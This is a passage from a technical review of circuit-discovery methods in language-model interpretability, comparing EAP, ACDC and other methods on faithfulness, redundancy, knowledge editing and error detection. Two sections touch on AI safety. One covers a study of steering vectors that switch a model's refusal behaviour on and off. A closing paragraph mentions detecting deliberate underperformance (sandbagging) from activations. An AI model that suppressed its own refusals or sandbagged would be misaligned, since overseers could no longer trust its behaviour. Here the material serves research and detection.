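When the circuit is known, researchers can count false and missing edges, which they can't do by measuring faithfulness in an ordinary model. The two tests also rank methods differently. Information flow routes and EAP-IG with blended inputs both score 0.71 on the known circuit, but the circuits from information flow routes are far less faithful in GPT-2 and Qwen. EAP with mean replacements recovers the known circuit better than EAP with corrupted activations (0.78 against 0.73), but does much worse on IOI in GPT-2. Patching every edge scores 0.28, well below chance. Using too few examples probably doesn't fully explain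 this, because it would normally move the score towards 0.5.

However, a single model is not enough to rank the methods. Tests on models with built-in circuits can show that a rule misses edges even under favourable conditions, but a rule that does well on them may still fail on GPT-2, whose training did not force each task into a small, separate set of components.

### Why rough estimates can rank edges well

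Mueller and colleagues describe attribution patching as a poor approximation of actual patching effects, citing the original EAP paper by Syed and colleagues, yet EAP does well on their benchmark. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Edge | Patching effect | EAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The squared correlation (R²) between the estimated and true effects is only 0.16, mostly because of one large overestimate. But a researcher who keeps the top three edges by estimate still gets the right three, because selection depends only on which edges lie above the cut-off. Most edges in a transformer have almost no effect on a given task, so separating these from the rest is often enough.

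Errors do more harm when the circuit has to be very small, or when they push an important edge below the cut-off, as happens where the output is flat. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 70% of the five heads with the largest patching effects. Their correction raised this to 83%.

Keeping more edges compensates for ranking them imprecisely. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC circuits to reach half of the model's accuracy.

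### What replaces the rest of the model

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) made this point in *Transformer circuit evaluation metrics are not robust*, which found that scores change greatly with the details of the ablation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, provide recent figures for four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small:

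| Circuit | Mean activations | Another prompt's activations | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit's score is furthest from 1 with mean activations and closest to 1 with activations from another prompt. The hand-made circuit, which Wang and colleagues found using mean activations, looks nearly complete when tested with means, but its score falls by a third with activations from another prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their faithfulness with activations from other prompts, which may give these two an advantage when they are tested the same way.

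Results also depend on whether the test keeps only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two procedures on the edges shared by several circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping all outgoing edges raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. This procedure tests the choice of nodes and gives little evidence about whether the edges are right.

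### Whether a circuit repeats the model's mistakes

A circuit should predict the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, but an average over prompts can hide whether it does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI prompts. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They then measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. With mean activations as replacements, the results were:

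| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Since there are only two names to choose from, the hand-made circuit gives the correct answer on 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Its overall agreement with the model is still about 98.8%, because the model is rarely wrong. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree 99.1% of the time without explaining anything about GPT-2.

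EAP-IG does best on errors, but its circuit contains a fifth of the model's edges. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all selected edges to match the model's full output distribution, without using the correct answer, so a wrong objective doesn't explain the circuits' failures on errors. However, errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits. In a follow-up with ACDC, giving errors half the weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on the other prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

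Part of the gap may arise because the model is less certain when it is wrong, so a small change can flip its answer. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared only prompts on which the model was about equally certain, the gap narrowed in several of the ARC tests but remained in all the IOI tests. On the Python documentation task, one EAP-IG circuit showed the opposite pattern, reproducing 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

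The missing errors have identifiable causes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues searched for heads to add to the hand-made IOI circuit and chose 63 head-position pairs. On new prompts, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to a median of 29.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, so the added heads do more than make the circuit worse at the task.

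Many of the recovered errors depend on the object in the sentence. The added heads read the object word and change what the inhibition heads send to the name movers. Replacing the information from a word such as "bone" with that from "snack" restored the correct name on 107 of 137 recovered errors. A circuit that predicts these errors therefore needs edges that would look irrelevant if the goal were only to explain how the model finds the right name.

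### Circuits from different inputs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits for the same task represent different mechanisms. The task is to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt has five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, and the model should then predict the target. The researchers drew all the tokens in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common words, and added a mixed control condition. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three sets of prompts in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

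| Model | Similarity within a band | Similarity between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands are slightly less similar than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable, but it does not show that the model handles rare and common words differently, because two circuits from the same band already differ almost as much, and each circuit works nearly as well on the other bands as on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, yet the circuits performed equally well on one another's prompts.

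The researchers also replaced the model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from another. In every model except the smallest, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. To check their methods, they trained small transformers to use one of two rules, depending on a cue. Their tests detected both mechanisms.

These results are good evidence that a difference between two graphs doesn't always mean a different mechanism, but they don't show that the circuits are fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits derived from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits derived from more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and it did not appear in a second task on subject–verb agreement. The circuits also merge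 all token positions, so they would not show differences in where an edge acts.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The main objection to treating a faithful circuit as an explanation is that if several graphs pass the same test, passing it can't establish that any one of them is the model's mechanism. Méloux and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found many that made no errors, often with several plausible interpretations each. The number grew quickly with network size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* builds on this work.

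Redundancy alone can produce many equally good circuits. Suppose a task needs 20 signals, ten of which can each travel along only one edge, while the other ten can each take either of two edges. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits of 20 edges, all fully faithful. Two of these circuits chosen at random share an average of 15 edges out of about 25 in total, so their similarity is about 0.6, close to that of two circuits from the same band in Pythia-160M.

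One response is to run the search several times and keep the edges that recur. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three conditions restored nearly all of the accuracy in every model with more than 70M parameters.

The invented example would give the same result. One edge from each redundant pair must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so a majority vote always produces a complete circuit. But both edges might be equally important to the model, and chance would then decide which one the vote keeps. Only the edges found in every run are likely to be unavoidable. Keeping the edges that recur across runs therefore helps remove noise, but the resulting majority circuit may be just another of the 1,024 circuits.

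Another reply is to require that the rest of the model fail at the task once the circuit is removed. This excludes circuits that the model can do without, but more than one circuit can still meet the requirement. All 1,024 circuits meet it, because each contains the ten edges with no alternative and the model fails without them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing any one of 69 of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero, yet those 69 still differed widely from one another.

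A third reply is to accept that there are many circuits and test whether they do the same thing. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used three different methods to obtain three vectors that control whether a model refuses a request, then used EAP-IG to find the circuit through which each vector acts. Any of the three circuits could largely replace the others, while random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 edges were enough for a faithfulness of 0.85.

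Cheng and colleagues report an overlap of about 90% or more between smaller and larger circuits, but they divide the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit. If a circuit of 300 edges shares 270 with one of 1,200, the overlap is 90%, but the Jaccard similarity is 0.22. Their tests of interchangeability are stronger evidence than the overlap.

Another option is to look for every edge that can carry a needed signal. In the example, that graph has 30 edges and is unique. Finding it takes a search that detects redundant edges, such as the combined removal and restoration searches of Chen and colleagues. This graph is larger than the task requires, but it describes what the model contains better than an arbitrary choice among the alternatives.

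### Rules missing from the benchmark

MIB's published comparison covers patching, gradients, learned masks and contributions within one forward pass. Neither it nor the shared-task submissions included composition scores, similar activations, co-influence, partial correlation or direct influence, so these results can't be used to compare, say, a composition score with EAP.

Composition scores would be the easiest to add to MIB, because it accepts any numerical edge scores. A researcher could submit a ranking of the edges by how far each score exceeds chance. These scores would probably do badly on faithfulness because they would be the same for every task, but how far they fell short would show how much can be learned from the weights alone.

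Functional networks fit MIB less well, because its graph does not allow undirected edges or edges within a layer. Testing the patch-effect graphs of Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri on MIB would also require rebuilding them with heads and MLPs as nodes. Until someone does this, the main test of the correlation edges in these graphs is the paired-patching check on selected pairs.

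## What the graphs are used for

Researchers use circuit graphs to compare models, to choose which weights to change and to detect wrong answers. Most of these studies reduce the graph to a list of heads, a set of weight matrices or a few statistics before using it. A method without edges might work just as well, but few of the studies test this.

### Comparing a model before and after training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG to look for attention heads that become active when further training teaches a model to reason at length. They studied two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions, which in distillation come from a stronger model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a problem and is rewarded for the correct ones.

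For each model, they scored the edges on competition mathematics problems, kept the top 5,000, filtered these further and listed the heads that remained. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's graph but not in the original model's.

After distillation, the graph still contained about two thirds of the original heads and all the MLPs, along with many new heads. During supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, about half the emergent heads appeared within 100 steps, and most stayed. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving, their number rose and fell with the reward, and the final set was small. GRPO's learning rate was 40 times lower in this comparison, which could explain the smaller set. But in Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500 at an even lower learning rate, so the contrast between the two training methods does not hold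 for every model.

The prompts may account for part of the difference between the graphs. For the original model, the clean prompt included the start of an ordinary answer, and the corrupted prompt included the start of a reasoning answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Park and colleagues swapped the two for the trained model. A head could therefore enter the graph because the text changed, even if training had not changed the head. Testing the same model with both arrangements would show how many heads differ for this reason.

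To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero in two distilled models. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
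| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Only in the original model's graph | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | From a TriviaQA graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Only in the original model's graph | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | From a TriviaQA graph | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

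In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, but removing heads found only in the original graph lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. These results are weak evidence that the emergent heads have a special role in reasoning.

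Removing about ten heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect, often reducing scores almost to zero. However, removing the TriviaQA heads had the same effect on the small distilled model, so near-zero scores may only mean that the model no longer works at all.

Park and colleagues also compared graphs of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. No heads appeared only in the graph with the mode on, while the graph with it off contained many more heads. Removing some of these extra heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. The AIME gain disappeared when the model had several attempts at each problem.

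None of these tests makes much use of the edges. Attribution patching of individual heads could produce the same kind of list, and the ablations don't show whether that list would be worse.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes more use of the edges. Its attribution graphs use learned features that capture what fine-tuning changed, so they cover only the difference in computation between a base model and a reasoning model. In a graph for the word "Wait", which often precedes a change of approach, the largest contributions came from features that directly promote such words, and features for checking the work or expressing uncertainty were absent. The paper also found similar proportions of each type of MLP neuron in the two models, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the overall computation fairly little. New heads can still appear in a graph, because a small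 change in a head's score can move it across the cut-off.

### Choosing which weights to edit

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model without retraining the whole model. An edited model often gives the new fact when asked directly but doesn't use it to answer questions that take several steps. For example, if an edit gives a football coach a new nationality, the model should also change its answer about the head of state of the coach's country.

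Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use a circuit graph to choose which weights to train. Their method, MCircKE, has three steps:

1. Combine the original facts into a question with several steps, and write a corrupted version about a different person.
2. Score all edges with EAP-IG and keep the strongest, for example 4,000 in GPT-2 Large.
3. Train on the new fact, but update only the weight matrices that these edges connect.

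The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it. Edges have no separate weights to edit, so changing a head's output matrix changes what the head sends to every receiver, including those outside the circuit.

The table compares the method with three others on the MQuAKE benchmark. ROME edits a single MLP layer, and CaKE trains the model on additional questions that use the new fact. Each cell gives the accuracy on questions with several steps, followed by the accuracy on direct questions:

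| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the whole model | 24.1 / 48.9 | 25.6 / 52.9 | 9.8 / 47.6 | 31.2 / 35.9 |
| ROME | 15.0 / 53.0 | 12.5 / 61.5 | 23.2 / 52.5 | 39.0 / 85.8 |
| CaKE | 35.0 / 71.7 | 40.5 / 76.7 | 56.3 / 85.3 | 35.4 / 84.5 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 / 64.9 | 49.0 / 73.9 | 59.3 / 85.2 | 46.2 / 87.9 |

Three other methods, MEMIT, WISE and AlphaEdit, stayed below 10% on the multi-step questions in both GPT-2 models. MCircKE has the best multi-step accuracy in every model, although its lead over CaKE in GPT-J is small. It also has an advantage over LoRA and ROME, because its circuit search uses a multi-step question much like those in the test. That question contains only the old facts, so it can't reveal the new answer, but it indicates which parts of the model the test will use.

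On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, Zhao, He and colleagues also varied which weights they trained:

| Weights trained | Multi-step questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 39.3% | 61.4% |
| All MLPs | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Random edges | 15.1% | 26.4% |
| Circuit | 67.7% | 73.2% |

Training only the MLPs mostly preserves accuracy on direct questions but not on multi-step ones, which supports the idea that attention heads must change too.

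The result for random edges is harder to interpret. By the formulas used earlier for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 candidate edges. A random sample of 4,000 would include connections to nearly every head and MLP, so training their weights should resemble training the whole model, but training the random edges scored far lower. The random edges may have been sampled differently.

The most useful comparison would be to rank heads and MLPs by their own patching effects and train the same number of matrices. Without this comparison, the results support training a selected part of the model, but not using edges to select it.

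With only 100 to 300 edges, accuracy stayed near 62% on direct questions but fell to about 25% on questions with four steps. Adding edges beyond 2,000 made little difference. The edits changed scores on two unrelated benchmarks by only 0.10 and 0.24 percentage points. Zhao, He and colleagues tested one edit at a time, so it is unclear whether many edits to the same heads would interfere with one another.

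### Finding where a steering vector acts

Cheng and colleagues rely more directly on the edges in their study of refusal. They applied EAP-IG to the same text with and without the steering vector, treating the steered run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted. An edge's score therefore estimates how much of the vector's effect passes along it.

In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, nearly all of the strongest edges led to the values of attention heads, to MLPs or to the final output. Almost none led to queries or keys, even though these account for at least two thirds of the inputs to attention heads. This suggests that the vector mainly changes what heads copy and has little effect on where they attend.

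Gradient estimates can miss edges into queries and keys when attention is saturated, but Cheng and colleagues also steered the models with all attention scores frozen at their unsteered values. Steering became only 8.83% less effective on average. This test requires no graph and is stronger evidence than the edge counts, but the counts gave a reason to run it. A graph that treated each head as one node with one input could not have separated edges into queries and keys from edges into values.

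### Detecting errors in reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and drew a graph at the last token of each step, with edges based on contributions within one forward pass. After removing the less influential parts, they described each graph with three groups of numbers:

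- Overall statistics, including the number of active features and how certain the model was of the next token.
- Node statistics, such as how active and influential the features were and which layers they were in.
- Measures of the graph's shape, including its density, its most central nodes and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

A standard classifier then learned to separate correct steps from wrong ones. The test problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The table gives the area under the curve for detecting wrong steps:

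| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, trained on the same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best method without a graph | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Graph, trained on Boolean | – | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Graph, trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | – | 0.57 |
| Graph, trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| Graph, trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The graph features do best on all three tasks, but they transfer poorly from one task to another. A classifier trained on arithmetic does worse on GSM8K than the best method without a graph, and accuracy is below chance in two of the six transfers. Training on all three tasks restores most of the accuracy, so the classifier seems to need examples of each kind of error.

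Even the best classifier, the one for arithmetic, would produce many false alarms. When it catches 95% of wrong steps, it also flags 37% of correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps are wrong, so about 97% of the flagged steps would be correct. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

The shape of the graph contributes little to the classifier. On arithmetic, removing the shape measures lowered the area under the curve from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. The node statistics also depend partly on edges, because a feature's influence is its effect on the output through the graph. A classifier that used only the transcoder features' activations would be a fairer comparison without edges.

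The comparison included classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, which scored only 0.53 to 0.56. These may be weak baselines, because each had to learn from 4,096 numbers per step and the Boolean training set contained only about 200 wrong steps. On two of the three tasks, the simpler classifier scored best on the token embedding, which contains none of the model's later computation.

Graphs drawn just before a step began, instead of at its end, still gave an area of 0.86 on arithmetic. The model had not yet written the error, so the graph may partly reflect how difficult the next step is. The number of operators can't fully explain the result, because the method kept its advantage when Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues compared only expressions with the same number of operators.

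Researchers also used the graphs to correct individual errors. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. Setting this feature to zero made the model add 7 first and reach the correct answer, 147. In another case, strengthening a feature corrected the answer. These interventions show that the two features mattered in those examples, but not that the statistical patterns used by the classifier generally cause errors.

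### Speech models and graph neural networks

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP's learned masks to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. These models turn recordings into vectors and don't predict words, so the researchers added a small classifier for each task. The table gives test accuracy on three of the six tasks:

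| Task and model | Full model | Weight and edge masks | Weight masks only | Masks on an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels, HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| Vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 74.3% |
| Consonants, HuBERT | 78.2% | 79.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| Consonants, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 57.6% |
| Keywords, HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 89.2% | 79.7% |
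| Keywords, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 78.1% |

Across all tasks, the circuits kept 0.3% to 7% of the edges. Adding edge masks raised accuracy in six of the twelve combinations of task and model and lowered it in the other six, with an average gain of 0.3 percentage points. Edge masks therefore make the circuit smaller but not reliably more accurate.

The last column shows that masks on an untrained Wav2Vec 2.0 recognised vowels better than the full pretrained model did with its classifier. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training, so a circuit can perform a task in a way that the original model does not. Wei and colleagues point out that circuits from pretrained models still usually do much better than those from untrained ones, which indicates that the pretrained circuits use some of what the model learned.

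A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a road map, as input. It keeps a vector for each place on the map and updates that vector using those of neighbouring places. MINAR, a toolbox by He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), adapts EAP and EAP-IG to these networks. The nodes in its circuit graph are individual neurons, so each edge corresponds to a single weight. Each neuron runs once for every place on the map, and MINAR averages the resulting scores.

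One test network had learned to compute shortest distances with the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In each round, the algorithm looks at every neighbour of a place, adds the neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that ten parameters would be enough. EAP and EAP-IG found exactly the predicted circuit among 18,240 edges, but ranking the weights by size found it too. Training had penalised unnecessary weights, so the large ones that remained were probably important.

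Attribution is more useful than weight size when one network performs several tasks, because weight size can't separate the tasks' circuits. In a network trained to find both shortest distances and reachable places, He and colleagues found that the model used the distance to decide reachability. Another network, trained on seven algorithms, reused parts of its circuits for related algorithms.

### Causal edges and stable signatures

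Editing a model and correcting its errors both require causal evidence, because they depend on a change to one part having a predictable effect. For MCircKE, this evidence is about the selected weight matrices as a group, and for the arithmetic example it is about one feature. Neither result requires every edge in the graph to be correct, and neither does the removal of induction by deleting two directions. Causal edges are necessary when the claim is about a route, as in the refusal study, or when a researcher wants to change what one head sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere.

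Detecting errors only requires a pattern that recurs under the same conditions. The influence of error nodes, one of the statistics used to check reasoning, can help predict a wrong step without explaining it. Recognising a task from patch effects, or deliberate underperformance from similar activations, also requires only a stable difference between graphs. The important tests for these uses are whether the pattern holds on new prompts and tasks, and whether simpler measurements work equally well.

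Only some comparisons between models require causal evidence. A stable graph is enough to follow how a model changes during training, and pruning needs only scores that predict which weights can be removed. But the claim that training has built a new reasoning pathway is causal. To support it, a researcher would have to block the proposed connections in the trained model and show that this harms reasoning more than blocking the same number of comparable connections.
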